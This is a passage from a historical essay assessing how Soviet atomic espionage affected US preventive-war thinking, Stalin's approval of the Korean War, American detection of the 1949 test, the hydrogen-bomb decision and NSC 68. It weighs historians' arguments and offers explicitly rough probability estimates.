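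Some officials also objected on moral grounds. Dean Acheson, Truman's Secretary of State, said in June 1950 that preventive war "would violate every moral principle of our people". Matthew Ridgway, the Army's chief of staff, called the 1954 proposal to provoke a war abhorrent. Opinion polls suggest most Americans also opposed preventive war. In July 1950 only 14 per cent wanted to respond to the invasion of South Korea by declaring war on the Soviet Union. In 1954 Gallup asked whether the country should go to war while it still had the advantage in atomic and hydrogen bombs, and 75 per cent said no.

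*Historical Trends on Preemption*, a study released by the Pentagon, identifies this aversion to starting a war as probably the most important reason for restraint. Truman's objection seems to have been more than prudence. He had already used atomic bombs on two cities, but in a war that Japan began, and he seems to have thought the difference mattered. The moral objection also explains why even people who overestimated the US arsenal rejected preventive war, which military weakness cannot explain.

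Finally, nobody knew what to do after winning. Forrestal said that conquering the Russians was one thing and finding out what to do with them afterwards was another. Eisenhower thought that occupying the defeated countries would be far beyond American resources, and once remarked that the only thing worse than losing a global war was winning one. RAND found no advocate of preventive war who had a plan for what came afterwards. This is a serious gap in their argument, because a bombed but unoccupied Soviet Union could have restarted its atomic programme, with a much stronger reason to use the weapons it built.

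The advocates of preventive war also had to show that a later war was likely. The diplomat George Kennan thought Stalin was much less reckless than Hitler, and that the West could contain Soviet power without a major war. People who agreed with him had little reason to start a war to prevent a later one. The Cold War's peaceful end shows that war was not inevitable, but it does not prove that Kennan was right about the odds, since the two sides might have been lucky.

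Of these reasons, the threat to Western Europe and the moral objection probably mattered most. The threat to Western Europe could dissuade even a planner who had no scruples about killing millions of Russians. People who had never seen a war plan also didn't take the idea seriously, because of the moral objection.

### How likely was it?

The danger of an American attack was very small between 1945 and August 1949, though the spies' defenders rely on it having been real. The strategist Bernard Brodie later described those who took preventive war seriously before 1950 as "a very small but earnest minority", and no president or Secretary of State was among them.

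The harder case is the extra year or two that the monopoly would probably have lasted without espionage, up to August 1950 or August 1951. In that period the United States would have had hundreds of bombs and no fear of atomic retaliation. In 1950, Time guessed that the Soviets had between ten and sixty bombs and called this a strong argument against attacking. Without the Soviet test, Americans could not have made that argument. They would also have been expecting the first Soviet bomb at any moment, so advocates of preventive war could have argued that this was the last chance to attack.

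Even so, most of the obstacles would have remained. Truman would still have been president, the Soviet army would still have been in Germany, and the British would still have owned the airfields. At a guess, the chance of a deliberate American attack in those extra months was a few per cent at most. It could have been higher if the Korean War had happened during a continuing monopoly, because people like Smith and Symington would have been urging Truman to widen a war against an enemy that could not hit back with atomic bombs.

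Even a small chance of such a war matters. At a probability of 3 per cent, the Harmon Report's upper figure of 2.7 million dead gives an expected toll of about 80,000, excluding deaths in Western Europe. The spies removed at most part of this risk. The first Soviet bomb made attacking the Soviet Union more dangerous, but it also gave Americans a new deadline, the date when Moscow would have enough bombs to cripple the United States. Matthews, Anderson and the 1954 study group were all responding to that deadline.

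## Did the Soviet bomb lead Stalin to approve the invasion of South Korea?

The Soviet bomb probably made Stalin somewhat more willing to approve the invasion of South Korea, but it was not his main reason. He kept refusing for five months after the test. When he explained his change of mind to the North Koreans in April 1950, he gave more weight to the communist victory in China and to information that the Americans did not want to fight. Russia released many of the Soviet documents in the 1990s, so historians can follow the decision almost step by step, but they still disagree about what changed his mind in January 1950.

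### From refusal to approval

Korea was a Japanese colony until 1945, when Soviet troops occupied the land north of the 38th parallel and American troops occupied the land south of it. By 1949 each half had a government that wanted to rule the whole country. *Should We Fear This?* (Weathersby, 2002) argues that Stalin cared about Korea mainly because he expected Japan to rearm and attack the Soviet Union through it.

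Kim Il Sung, the North Korean leader, visited Moscow in March 1949 and asked Stalin for permission to attack the South. Stalin refused, saying that the North Korean army was not overwhelmingly stronger than the South's, that American troops were still in the South and would interfere, and that breaking the Soviet-American agreement on the 38th parallel would make American interference more likely. He did not object in principle, and said that if the South attacked first, the North could counterattack and everyone would understand.

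For the next few months Stalin was more worried about an attack by the South. He thought the Americans were withdrawing their troops to free the South Korean army to invade. In fact the South Korean government dreaded the withdrawal. The general in charge of the American advisers told the South Koreans that if they invaded the North, the advisers would leave and economic aid would stop. The Soviet ambassador in Pyongyang, Terentii Shtykov, had plenty of informants in Seoul, but he repeated Stalin's suspicions back to him.

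American forces left in June and the South did not invade, so one of the three reasons no longer applied. In early September Stalin considered a smaller plan of Kim Il Sung's, to seize the Ongjin peninsula on the west coast and some nearby land. On 24 September the Politburo, the Communist Party's top committee, turned this down too. It expected even a small operation to start a full war, for which the North was not ready, and thought a long war would give the Americans a reason to intervene. Andrei Gromyko, by then deputy foreign minister, had helped write the earlier drafts. In one he warned that "the Americans will certainly move their troops into South Korea". In another he predicted that Washington would take the matter to the United Nations and get its consent to send troops, which is close to what happened nine months later.

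This refusal came less than four weeks after the Soviet bomb test. In October Shtykov let North Korean troops attack positions along the border, and on 30 October Stalin told him that such provocations could lead the enemy "to launch a big war". Kim Donggil (2011), in *Stalin's Korean U-Turn*, adds two more signs of caution. Stalin and Mao Zedong, the Chinese leader, agreed by telegram in October that there should be no war in Korea. On 16 December Mao told Stalin in Moscow that China needed three to five years of peace, and Stalin agreed again.

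Six weeks later he changed his mind. Kim Il Sung, who by then had asked at least 48 times, raised the matter again in January, and Stalin replied on 30 January in a telegram that the National Security Archive has since published. Stalin wrote that such a large undertaking needed thorough preparation, "so that there would not be too great a risk", and that he was ready to help. He also asked North Korea for at least 25,000 tons of lead a year. On 2 February, while Mao was still in Moscow, Stalin added that Kim Il Sung must tell nobody, including other North Korean leaders and the Chinese.

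### What Stalin told the North Koreans

Kim Il Sung and his foreign minister, Pak Hon-yong, were in the Soviet Union from 30 March to 25 April 1950. The best evidence of Stalin's reasons for approving the invasion is a summary of what he told them, written by the International Department of the party's Central Committee. In 1995, Weathersby's *New Russian Documents on the Korean War* reported that no record of these talks was available. Two Russian scholars, Evgenii Bajanov and Natalia Bajanova, later quoted the summary in a manuscript that was still unpublished in 2011. Most people know it from Weathersby, who reproduces it in English. The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Record of a Conversation of Cde. Stalin with Kim Il Sung* (1950), which probably comes from the same visit, is about minerals, railways, shipyards and farming.

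According to the summary, Stalin began with China. He said the communist victory in the civil war there had freed Chinese troops to help in Korea if necessary, and had shown that the Americans would not fight to save an ally in Asia. The Soviet Union and China had since signed a treaty of alliance, which would make the Americans even more hesitant. He said information from the United States confirmed this: "The prevailing mood is not to interfere." He brought up the bomb only after these points, saying that it reinforced the American mood, as did the strength of the Soviet position in Pyongyang.

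Stalin mentioned the bomb in only half a sentence, as a reason why the Americans would hesitate. He did not suggest that it would protect the Soviet Union if they fought anyway. Weathersby told an interviewer in American RadioWorks' *Stalin's Go-ahead* that the Chinese victory mattered most because it showed American weakness. In her account, if the Americans would not fight for "the big prize of China", they would not fight for Korea. She treats the bomb as an extra reason for Stalin to approve the invasion.

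Stalin was still nervous, and he set conditions. Mao had to agree to the attack. The war had to be quick, so the Americans would have no time to react. It was to start with fighting on the Ongjin peninsula, which would help disguise who had started it. And if the Americans did send troops, Stalin would not send Soviet troops to help. Kim Il Sung assured Stalin that the war would be over in three days. Pak promised that 200,000 party members would lead an uprising in the South.

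On 13 May, Kim Il Sung told Mao that Stalin now thought the situation had changed. Mao wanted Stalin to confirm this, so at 11:30 that night his foreign minister, Zhou Enlai, visited the Soviet ambassador to ask for an urgent answer, according to Roshchin (1950), in *Ciphered Telegram, Roshchin to Cde. Filippov [Stalin]*. Stalin confirmed it the next day and said the attack would have to wait if the Chinese disagreed. Mao consented, though Weathersby points out that he had just signed an alliance he badly needed and could hardly refuse.

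On 21 June Kim Il Sung reported that the South had learned of the plan, and asked to attack along the whole border at once instead of starting at Ongjin. Stalin agreed the same day. North Korea invaded on 25 June. Weathersby thinks this change made American intervention much more likely, because the attack now looked like the German invasions of the Second World War.

### Was the bomb a cause?

Bajanov attributes Stalin's change of mind to both the Soviet bomb and the Communist victory in China. Burr (2009), in *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949*, also thinks the bomb emboldened Stalin to support the invasion. Kim Donggil objects that Stalin opposed a war in Korea until the end of December 1949, although by October the Soviet Union had tested its bomb and Mao had proclaimed the People's Republic. History News Network makes the same point about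 Stalin's refusal in September, when the test should have given him the most confidence.

However, the September refusal is weaker evidence than it looks. The bomb could deter the Americans only if they knew about it, and Stalin had tried to keep the test secret. Gromyko was already drafting the refusal on 21 September, two days before Truman announced the test and three days before the Politburo's decision. Burr thinks the announcement probably stunned the Soviet leaders, who did not know that the Americans could detect a test. So when they considered the Ongjin plan, they probably assumed that Washington still believed it had a monopoly.

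The rebuke in October and the talk with Mao in December better support Kim Donggil's argument. By then the Soviet bomb was public knowledge, and Stalin was as cautious as before. The bomb was therefore probably not enough to change his mind, but it could still have been necessary. Suppose Stalin would approve an attack only if he put the chance of American intervention below 30 per cent, and in March 1949 he put it at 70. The American withdrawal from Korea lowers his estimate by 10 points, the Chinese victory by 15 and the bomb by 10, which leaves 35. New information from Washington then lowers it by another 10, to 25, and triggers his approval. Without the bomb, the same information would have lowered it only to 35, and he would have refused.

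If the information had taken off 25 points instead, Stalin would have approved with or without the bomb. The numbers are invented, and nobody can recover the real ones, but they show that Kim Donggil's objection only rules out the bomb as a sufficient cause. Stalin might still have refused without it, depending on how strong his other reasons were.

### What changed in January?

Weathersby thinks the information from Washington was the most important reason. In late December 1949 the US government adopted NSC-48, a secret policy paper on Asia that committed American forces to defend Japan and the Philippines but not Korea or Taiwan. Weathersby suggests that Stalin learned of it from Donald Maclean, a British diplomat who spied for him, and concluded that he could now take more risks throughout East Asia. In January Stalin also agreed to a new treaty with China, recognised Ho Chi Minh's communist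 government in Vietnam, and told the Japanese communists to be more aggressive.

This fits the dates well, but Weathersby admits that she cannot be certain which information Stalin meant. Maclean is also an unlikely source, since he had left Washington for Cairo in 1948, though another agent could have supplied the paper. If one did, the stolen policy paper may have contributed more to the Korean War than the stolen bomb design.

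Kim Donggil replies that the Soviet and Chinese leaders did not believe American statements of this kind. On 12 January, Secretary of State Acheson described in a speech a defensive line that excluded Korea. Five days later, Mao told Soviet officials that the speech was a smokescreen for a plan to occupy Taiwan. This is a good argument against the popular view that Acheson's speech caused the war. It is a weaker argument against Weathersby, because Stalin could distrust a speech and still believe a secret paper that Americans had written for each other.

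The Chinese historian Shen Zhihua argues in *Revisiting Stalin's and Mao's Motivations in the Korean War* (2020) that Stalin approved the invasion mainly because a war in Asia would let him go on using the naval base at Port Arthur, on the Chinese coast. The Soviet Union had had the use of the base and the railway leading to it since 1945, and Mao wanted both back. In treaty talks with Mao on 28 January, Moscow accepted in principle that China would recover them within three years, but added that the Soviet Union could share them if either country was at war in Asia. Two days later Stalin sent his telegram to Kim Il Sung. A victory would also have helped Stalin, since South Korea had the ports of Pusan and Inchon. Shen's *Safeguarding the Soviet Union's Strategic Interests in Far East* argues that Stalin would get what he wanted however the war ended.

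The two-day gap is striking, but Stalin was answering a request that had reached him before the Chinese made their final demands. He also would not lose the base for nearly three years, so he had no need to hurry. Kim Donggil adds that icebreakers kept the Soviet port of Vladivostok open and that North Korea already had several ice-free harbours. *The Korean War in the Context of Sino-Soviet Relations* (Weathersby 2013), a review of Shen's book, accepts that the lost bases mattered but says they cannot fully explain the decision. However much Stalin wanted new ports, he would not have risked a war with the United States to get them.

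Kim Donggil goes further and argues that Stalin did not mind if the Americans intervened. Stalin had wanted China to lead the revolution in Asia and draw American attention away from Europe. In January 1950 this plan seemed to be failing. Mao was negotiating hard, Britain had recognised his government, and Washington was trying to pull him away from Moscow. Stalin feared that Mao would become another Tito, the Yugoslav communist who had broken with him in 1948. In Kim's account, Stalin expected a war next to China to turn Beijing and Washington against each other. North Korea would win if the Americans stayed out. If they intervened, they would be stuck in Asia, perhaps fighting the Chinese, and China would need Soviet help.

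If Kim Donggil is right that Stalin was content to have the Americans intervene, the bomb did not help cause the war, because its only role in Stalin's argument of April 1950 was to keep them out.

### The letter to Gottwald

Kim Donggil's best evidence is a letter that Stalin sent on 27 August 1950 to Klement Gottwald, the president of Czechoslovakia. Gottwald had asked why the Soviet delegate was boycotting the UN Security Council in June, and so was not there to veto its support for South Korea. *Did Stalin Lure the United States into the Korean War?* prints Stalin's answer in full, with opposing comments by Kim and the American historian William Stueck.

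Stalin told Gottwald that he had stayed away partly to give the American government "a free hand" to commit more foolishness. He said the United States was now "entangled" in Korea, losing prestige and distracted from Europe. If it also drew China into the war, it would overextend itself and be unable to fight a third world war for some time, which would give the communists time to strengthen their position in Europe. Kim Donggil takes this as what Stalin had wanted all along. He argues that Stalin had little need to make excuses in August, because North Korea was still winning.

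In Kim and Stueck's *Did Stalin Lure the United States into the Korean War?*, Stueck replies that Stalin was reassuring a nervous ally. Stalin had kept up the boycott against his senior aides' advice and had just reversed himself by sending the delegate back, so he had a mistake to explain even if the war was going well.

Stueck is more convincing. The boycott began on 13 January, over China's seat at the UN, more than two weeks before Stalin told Kim Il Sung that he would help, so it cannot have started as a trap for the Americans in Korea, though Stalin could have continued it for that reason. In his private orders before the war, he also repeatedly tried to keep the Americans out. On 20 June, for example, Shtykov asked to let North Korean troops use Soviet ships for landings. Stalin agreed but kept Soviet personnel off the ships, because they might give the Americans "a pretext for interference".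 On 1 July, just after Truman had committed American forces, Stalin urged the North Koreans to push on, because a quick victory would leave less chance for intervention.

The day after he wrote to Gottwald, Stalin told Kim Il Sung in a message that he had no doubt the foreign troops would soon be driven out of Korea. That outcome would have been unwelcome if he had really wanted the Americans to be stuck there. He seems to have told both men what would reassure them.

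Stalin's treatment of China is harder to interpret. In July he approved of moving Chinese troops to the Korean border and promised to try to give them air cover, which suggests that he wanted them ready to fight. But according to Shen, Mao considered sending Chinese soldiers in disguise while the North was still ahead, and Stalin blocked the idea. When the North Korean army collapsed in October, Stalin pressed Mao to intervene. Mao at first declined, and on 13 October Stalin told Kim Il Sung that further resistance was hopeless and that he should evacuate his forces. Stalin probably would not have given up so easily if he had wanted a war between China and the United States from the start.

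The letter is still useful evidence that, two months into the war, Stalin saw advantages in a situation he had tried to avoid. By June 1951, Chinese troops had removed the danger to the Soviet border, and he was telling Mao that there was no need to end the war quickly. He argued that a long war teaches the Chinese modern fighting and "shakes up the Truman regime" (quoted by Weathersby). Kim Donggil is probably right about this later attitude but wrong to date it to January 1950.

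### Why a few bombs were not parity

In 1950 the Soviet Union had a handful of atomic bombs and the United States had nearly 300. An arsenal as small as Stalin's might make the Americans hesitate before sending troops to Korea, but it would be much less useful if they sent them anyway.

Stalin acted as if he understood this. In April he told Kim Il Sung that the Soviet Union had "serious challenges elsewhere", especially in the West, and would not fight in Korea. Just before the invasion he pulled his military advisers back from the front, apparently because he feared that the enemy would capture one. In October he sent aircraft and tanks to China, but at first he forbade their use at the front and ordered the Soviet crews to wear Chinese uniforms. From 1 November Soviet fighters fought American planes over the Yalu, the river between China and Korea, but their pilots were not allowed to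 pursue them over enemy-held territory.

Stalin also seems to have seldom counted on the bomb when he argued for taking risks. In October 1950, trying to persuade Mao to send troops, he asked whether they should fear a big war with the United States. "In my opinion, we should not," he wrote, because together they were stronger than the Americans and the British, and Japan and Germany could not yet help the other side. He added that if war was inevitable, it was better to fight now than in a few years, when Japan would have rearmed. Some Americans were making the same argument for preventive war against him at the time. Weathersby thinks Stalin's argument was bravado, which is plausible because he was careful in practice. But in the passages she quotes, he talked about armies and allies and did not mention the Soviet bomb, even though he was trying to sound fearless.

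### Did the spies contribute to the war?

Haynes and Klehr doubt that Stalin, whom they call "rarely a risk-taker", would have armed North Korea and authorised the invasion if the Soviet Union had not tested an atomic bomb in 1949. Without one, they say, he might have feared that Truman would stop the invasion by threatening to use atomic weapons.

The spies made this difference only if, without them, the Soviet bomb would have come too late to influence Stalin's decision. A delay of just over five months would have left him without a bomb when he sent his telegram in January 1950, and a delay of ten months would have left him without one on the day of the invasion. Spying probably saved the Soviets one to two years, so this part of the claim is likely true, with a probability of perhaps 80%. It applies much more to Fuchs and Hall than to the Rosenbergs, whom Judge Kaufman blamed for the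 war. According to History News Network, what Julius Rosenberg got from his brother-in-law probably gave Moscow little or no new information.

The evidence is weaker for the other part of the claim, that Stalin would have refused without a bomb. In the refusals of 1949 that Weathersby quotes, Stalin and his officials worry about American troops, Japanese troops and the United Nations. They never mention American atomic bombs or suggest waiting for more Soviet ones, though they may have thought the danger too obvious to state. But by the spring of 1950, several of the things that worried them had changed for reasons unrelated to the Soviet bomb. American troops had left, China could send soldiers, and Washington seemed to have given up on defending Korea.

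If the first Soviet test had been due in 1951 or 1952 instead, Stalin would still have had the Chinese victory, the treaty and the information from the United States. He had blockaded Berlin in 1948 without a bomb. He had avoided shooting there, but in Korea the North Koreans would do the fighting. He might even have been more confident without the 1949 test, because it helped alarm Washington into considering a big military build-up in the spring of 1950.

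On the other hand, Stalin would have known that his bomb was coming, and he had good reason to wait for it before acting in Korea. He faced no deadline there like the one he had faced over Berlin, where a West German state was about to be created. Waiting had drawbacks, since the South Korean army was growing and Congress had approved $100 million in aid to the country in March, but a cautious man might have accepted them, and Stalin had put Kim Il Sung off many times before.

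If Stalin had waited, the war might have come a year or two later, or not at all. Weathersby told American RadioWorks that Stalin would never have approved the invasion if the United States had made clear that it would defend South Korea. A delay would have given Washington more time to make that commitment, although it might not have done so. Haynes and Klehr also suggest that if the spying had been less successful, the Soviet bomb might not have come until after Stalin's death in March 1953. That would have required a delay of three and a half years, which is longer than the evidence supports.

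At a guess, there is a 25% chance that Stalin would have refused to approve the invasion in 1950 if he had not had a bomb. Multiplying this by the 80% chance that he would not have had one without the spies gives about a 20% chance that the invasion of June 1950 would not have happened without spying. The chance that there would have been no Korean war at all is lower, perhaps 10%, because Stalin might only have postponed the invasion.

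The Korean War is usually estimated to have killed two to three million people. Most were Korean, many were civilians, and more than 36,000 were American. According to Weathersby, China's dead and wounded numbered many hundreds of thousands. If there was a one in ten chance that the spies' help led to the war, their expected share of the deaths would be 200,000 to 300,000.

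## How did Washington react to the loss of its monopoly?

Truman's government responded to the Soviet test by building more fission bombs, committing to the hydrogen bomb, and ordering a policy review that became NSC 68. The test was the main cause of the hydrogen-bomb decision. It mattered less to the growth in fission bombs, which officials were already planning, and to the huge rise in defence spending, which Truman resisted until North Korea invaded the South.

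### How the Americans found out

The United States started looking for Soviet tests only just in time. In 1947 Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, discovered that nobody was watching for them, and that September the air force took on the job. Oppenheimer doubted it could be done, because he expected the debris from a bomb exploded high in the air to be too fine to catch. According to Invention & Technology's *How To Detect An Atomic Bomb*, Frederick Henriques, chief scientist of a small company called Tracerlab, then calculated that the vaporised bomb would condense into larger particles. American tests in the Pacific in 1948 confirmed his calculation.

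By the spring of 1949, B-29s fitted with paper filters were flying regular routes out of Alaska. On 3 September one of them exposed a filter for three hours at 18,000 feet, east of the Kamchatka Peninsula. The filter was barely radioactive enough to count as an alert, but a second filter from the same aircraft gave a much higher reading. The system had raised 111 earlier alerts, all with natural causes. *Atomic Shield*, the Commission's official history by Hewlett and Duncan, follows the next five months almost day by day.

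Tracerlab's chemists dissolved the filters and separated out the products of fission. Each radioactive isotope has a half-life, the time in which half of it decays. A bomb produces its isotopes in known proportions, so their proportions in a sample show how long ago it exploded. Molybdenum-99, for example, has a half-life of 2.75 days, and barium-140 one of 12.75 days. After eight days, the shares left are:

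molybdenum: 0.5^(8/2.75) ≈ 13 per cent

barium: 0.5^(8/12.75) ≈ 65 per cent

By then the ratio of molybdenum to barium has fallen to a fifth of its starting value. A chemist who measures that ratio can work out when the isotopes formed without knowing how much debris there was. If several isotopes give the same date, they probably came from an explosion. A reactor makes isotopes over weeks or months, so the slow-decaying ones build up and the dates would disagree.

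Tracerlab put the explosion at midnight Greenwich time on 29 August, only an hour off the actual time. The air force's own report, which Burr (2009) describes, gave a more cautious range of 27 to 30 August. It also concluded that the bomb had a plutonium core inside a uranium shell, like the one dropped on Nagasaki.

By 14 September about 95 per cent of the experts accepted that the Soviets had tested a bomb, but Louis Johnson, the Secretary of Defense, sided with the other 5 per cent. The evidence was indirect, the test had come months earlier than most experts had predicted, and a reactor accident could also have released fission products. On 19 September a panel under Vannevar Bush found that hundreds of samples from across the northern hemisphere matched in age and composition, and concluded that they came from a single large explosion. The next day Truman told David Lilienthal, the Commission's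 chairman, that he was still not certain the Russians had the bomb.

Truman also wanted to delay any announcement, because Britain had just devalued the pound, strikes were looming in the US, and the UN General Assembly was meeting in New York. But about 300 people already knew, so a leak was likely. According to *The leak that brought the H-bomb debate out of the cold* (Wellerstein, 2021), his advisers also argued that the Soviets might soon announce the test themselves, and that the government would look better if it spoke first and seemed calm. Truman gave way on 23 September, but his statement mentioned only an "atomic explosion", not a bomb.

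Most newspapers took the news calmly. Members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy were more alarmed. When thunder shook their hearing room, someone exclaimed, "My God, that must be Number Two!" A few members talked vaguely of military reprisals.

### Why the forecasts were wrong

The CIA's forecasts became more precise but less accurate over time, according to Steury's *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005).

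| Date of forecast | Earliest date for a Soviet bomb | Likeliest date |
|---|---|---|
| October 1946 | 1950 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| December 1947 | 1951 | None given, but doubtful before 1953 |
| July 1948 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
| 24 August 1949 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |

On 20 September 1949, three weeks after the first Soviet atomic test, CIA analysts who had not heard about it repeated that mid-1953 was the most probable date for a Soviet bomb.

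The analysts had relied on pre-war geological surveys, which suggested that the Soviet Union had too little uranium, even though better evidence was available. In early 1947 a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was sending 30 tons of very pure calcium to the Soviet Union every month. American factories made three to five tons a year. The only plausible use for so much calcium was to extract uranium metal, and 30 tons was enough for up to 60 tons of uranium a month. The analysts decided that the Soviets could not have that much ore and trusted the surveys instead.

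They explained away other evidence too. In a July 1949 estimate, which the National Security Archive has published, they noted signs that the Soviets had finished a plant for extracting plutonium, but suggested that the Soviets might have built it before they had anything to extract. The plant had already delivered its first product in February.

In October the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told the Joint Committee that the agency's forecast of the first Soviet bomb had been off by only "a few months". He was counting from mid-1950, a date the agency had called no more than "remotely possible" (Atomic Archive, *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*). The forecast was off by almost four years if measured from the date the agency had considered most likely.

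The analysts did not know about the spies, but that explains at most about half of their mistake. If espionage saved the Soviets one to two years, they would still have beaten the date the CIA thought most likely by about two years or more without it. Washington would have had a similar shock, but later.

### More fission bombs

The Soviet test added urgency to an expansion that was already being planned. Earlier in 1949, Truman had asked Johnson, Lilienthal and Dean Acheson, the Secretary of State, to consider a military request for many more bombs. Their staffs had drafted a report by 14 September, when few officials knew of the explosion. It proposed $30 million of work at Hanford and a new diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, which the Commission estimated would cost up to $350 million.

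Truman approved the plan on 19 October but refused to ask Congress for extra money that autumn, partly because he did not want to exaggerate his government's reaction to the Soviet bomb. So the Commission had to start with $30 million from its existing budget. This disappointed Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the Joint Committee and thought the country could never have enough atomic bombs.

The larger expansion came after the Korean War began in June 1950. Ojserkis, in *The United States & the Beginning of the Cold War Arms Race*, attributes the construction of what were then the largest nuclear weapons plants to fear that Korea was the start of a wider war. The Chinese revolution and Fuchs's confession cannot explain the October 1949 plan, because officials had drafted it before Mao proclaimed the People's Republic and Fuchs did not confess until January 1950.

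### The hydrogen bomb

Scientists at Los Alamos had spent years studying the hydrogen bomb, which they called the Super, and were already planning a fusion experiment for 1951. But the idea had little political support before the Soviet test. Truman seems not to have known about it until early October 1949.

Within a week of Truman's announcement, Strauss was drafting a memorandum to his fellow commissioners. He argued that the United States had lost an absolute advantage and that only a "quantum jump" in weapons could restore it. Edward Teller and the Berkeley physicists Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez made the same case in Washington and Los Alamos, and McMahon adopted it.

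On 30 October the Commission's General Advisory Committee, a panel of scientists under Oppenheimer, advised against an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. It thought the effort had a better than even chance of success within five years, but would take resources from fission weapons. The committee also objected to the bomb itself, because its power had no limit in theory and so nobody could confine its use to military targets. Six members called it "a weapon of genocide". Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted the United States to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build it.

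The two sides disagreed about what would happen if the Soviet Union built the hydrogen bomb and the United States did not. Oppenheimer's committee thought that American fission bombs would still be enough for retaliation. The Joint Chiefs thought this would be "intolerable", and McMahon told Truman that it would make catastrophe all but certain. McMahon also saw no moral difference between one huge explosion and many smaller ones that did as much damage. Strauss (1949), *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, doubts that moral arguments would restrain Moscow, because "a government of atheists" would ignore them.

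The members of the Atomic Energy Commission split over whether to develop the hydrogen bomb. David Lilienthal and two others opposed going ahead for the time being. Lewis Strauss and Gordon Dean wanted to approach Moscow secretly about international control, and to build the bomb if that failed.

In a television debate on 1 November 1949 about whether the atomic programme was too secretive, Senator Edwin Johnson of Colorado argued that it was not. In doing so, he revealed that American scientists wanted a bomb a thousand times as powerful as the one dropped on Nagasaki. The Washington Post reported this on 18 November. When Lilienthal made a last plea for delay, in a meeting of about ten minutes on 31 January 1950, Truman replied that Johnson's remark had caused so much excitement that he had no choice but to go ahead.

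Wellerstein thinks the leak probably forced Truman to act. It may have affected the timing more than the result, since the Joint Chiefs, most of the Joint Committee and, more reluctantly, Acheson were all in favour by late January. Truman also told Lilienthal that Russian behaviour left him no choice.

Truman's directive was more modest than the headlines suggested. It told the Commission to carry on developing every kind of atomic weapon, and counted the hydrogen bomb among them (Truman (1950), in *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*). In practice, this meant finding out whether a hydrogen bomb was possible. The design that Los Alamos was studying, and that Fuchs had described to Moscow, did not work.

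China played a minor part in the decision. On 26 January Acheson told Lilienthal that the Soviet threat and the Nationalist collapse in China made it hard to resist demands for bigger weapons. Fuchs seems to have played no part. He signed his confession four days before Truman's announcement, when the argument was nearly over, and Hewlett and Duncan do not mention him in their account of the debate.

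Fuchs's confession had more influence on the decisions that followed. Military leaders now had to assume that Moscow knew whatever he knew, and in February they asked for an all-out programme to develop the hydrogen bomb. On 10 March Truman agreed that the work was of the highest urgency and that planning for production should begin.

### NSC 68 and the defence budget

Truman's directive of 31 January also ordered a review of national strategy "in the light of the probable fission bomb capability" of the Soviet Union and its possible hydrogen bomb. The review produced *NSC 68*, so the Soviet test led directly to the paper. Mao's victory added to the sense of danger among Paul Nitze's team as they wrote it.

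Nitze wanted to raise security spending to about $50 billion a year, but he kept the figure out of NSC 68 because, as he admitted in 1953, other officials would not have approved the paper with it included. His caution was justified. Ojserkis reports that in May 1950, a month after receiving the paper, Truman sent Congress the lowest military budget proposal of the post-war era and asked whether the Pentagon could cut another half a billion dollars.

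After the invasion of South Korea in June 1950, Truman adopted NSC 68 and defence spending rose sharply. According to *NSC 68 and the Soviet threat* (1991), it was 6.9 per cent of US national output in fiscal 1951, 12.7 per cent in fiscal 1952 and 13.8 per cent in fiscal 1953. Fiscal 1951 began on 1 July 1950, so all three figures are for years of war.

Truman gave two accounts of what would have happened without the Korean War. In 1951, while asking Congress for money, he said he would still have increased the budget, though by less. In January 1953 he told a journalist that without Stalin's mistake in Korea, the United States would have "completely disarmed". Neither remark is reliable, but the May 1950 budget fits the later remark better.

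Burr says the loss of the monopoly had a decisive effect on American policy, while Ojserkis thinks the military build-up would probably not have happened without the Korean War or something like it. Burr's view fits the writing of NSC 68, and Ojserkis's fits the rise in military spending. Ojserkis adds that the war mattered mainly because it changed what Americans thought Stalin might do in Europe, where the Soviet army was much stronger than the Western ones.

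The Soviet bomb may still have affected how much Truman spent after June 1950. If the United States had kept its monopoly, he might have relied on it to protect Europe and funded fewer divisions.

### What the spy cases cost

The exposure of the spies did political damage that the Soviet bomb alone would not have done. In January 1950, a jury convicted Alger Hiss, a former State Department official, of perjury. A week after Fuchs's arrest that February, Senator Joseph McCarthy claimed that 205 communists were working in the State Department. Fuchs had nothing to do with the department, but his case made it easier to believe that traitors had helped the Soviet Union get the bomb.

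The hunt for disloyal Americans had begun well before his arrest. Truman had ordered loyalty checks on federal employees in 1947. In May 1949 senators attacked the Atomic Energy Commission for giving a fellowship to a communist student, who was not doing secret work, and for losing a bottle of uranium at a laboratory near Chicago. The Commission recovered all but about four grams of the uranium. Senator Bourke Hickenlooper accused Lilienthal of "incredible mismanagement", and the hearings ran all summer. One scientist at Oak Ridge asked to stop working with plutonium because he feared for his reputation.

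Most of the Joint Committee cleared the Commission, but the hearings exhausted Lilienthal, who resigned that winter. The hearings also failed to uncover the real thefts. Fuchs's arrest showed that the fear of spies had some basis and made any scientist with a doubtful past or unpopular opinions more vulnerable. In 1954 the Commission withdrew Oppenheimer's security clearance after hearings in which his opposition to the hydrogen bomb was among the charges.

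Fuchs also damaged the already weak atomic cooperation with Britain. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 banned sharing most atomic information with any foreign country. In September 1949, as the radioactive cloud from the Soviet test headed across the Atlantic, the Commission's general manager risked breaking this law by asking the British to collect samples. They did, and their results helped confirm the test. According to Burr, spies in the British Embassy later told the Soviets how the Americans had detected it.

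That autumn the American and British governments were discussing a closer partnership, though the Under Secretary of State saw little hope of agreement. The talks failed after Fuchs's arrest. Time's *The Atom* described the proof of lax British security as a vindication of Strauss, who opposed sharing. Britain tested its own bomb in 1952, and Congress did not allow close cooperation again until 1958.

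The earlier case of Alan Nunn May came at a bad time for international control. News of the spy ring in Canada broke in February 1946, while Congress was writing the Atomic Energy Act and Acheson's committee was finishing its plan. The affair strengthened the supporters of strict secrecy. It probably also made Americans less willing to share knowledge or give up bombs before controls were in place. Gromyko rejected putting controls first that June. But the Baruch Plan faced so many other obstacles that it would very likely have failed even without the Nunn May case.

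### A bigger arms race, or an earlier one?

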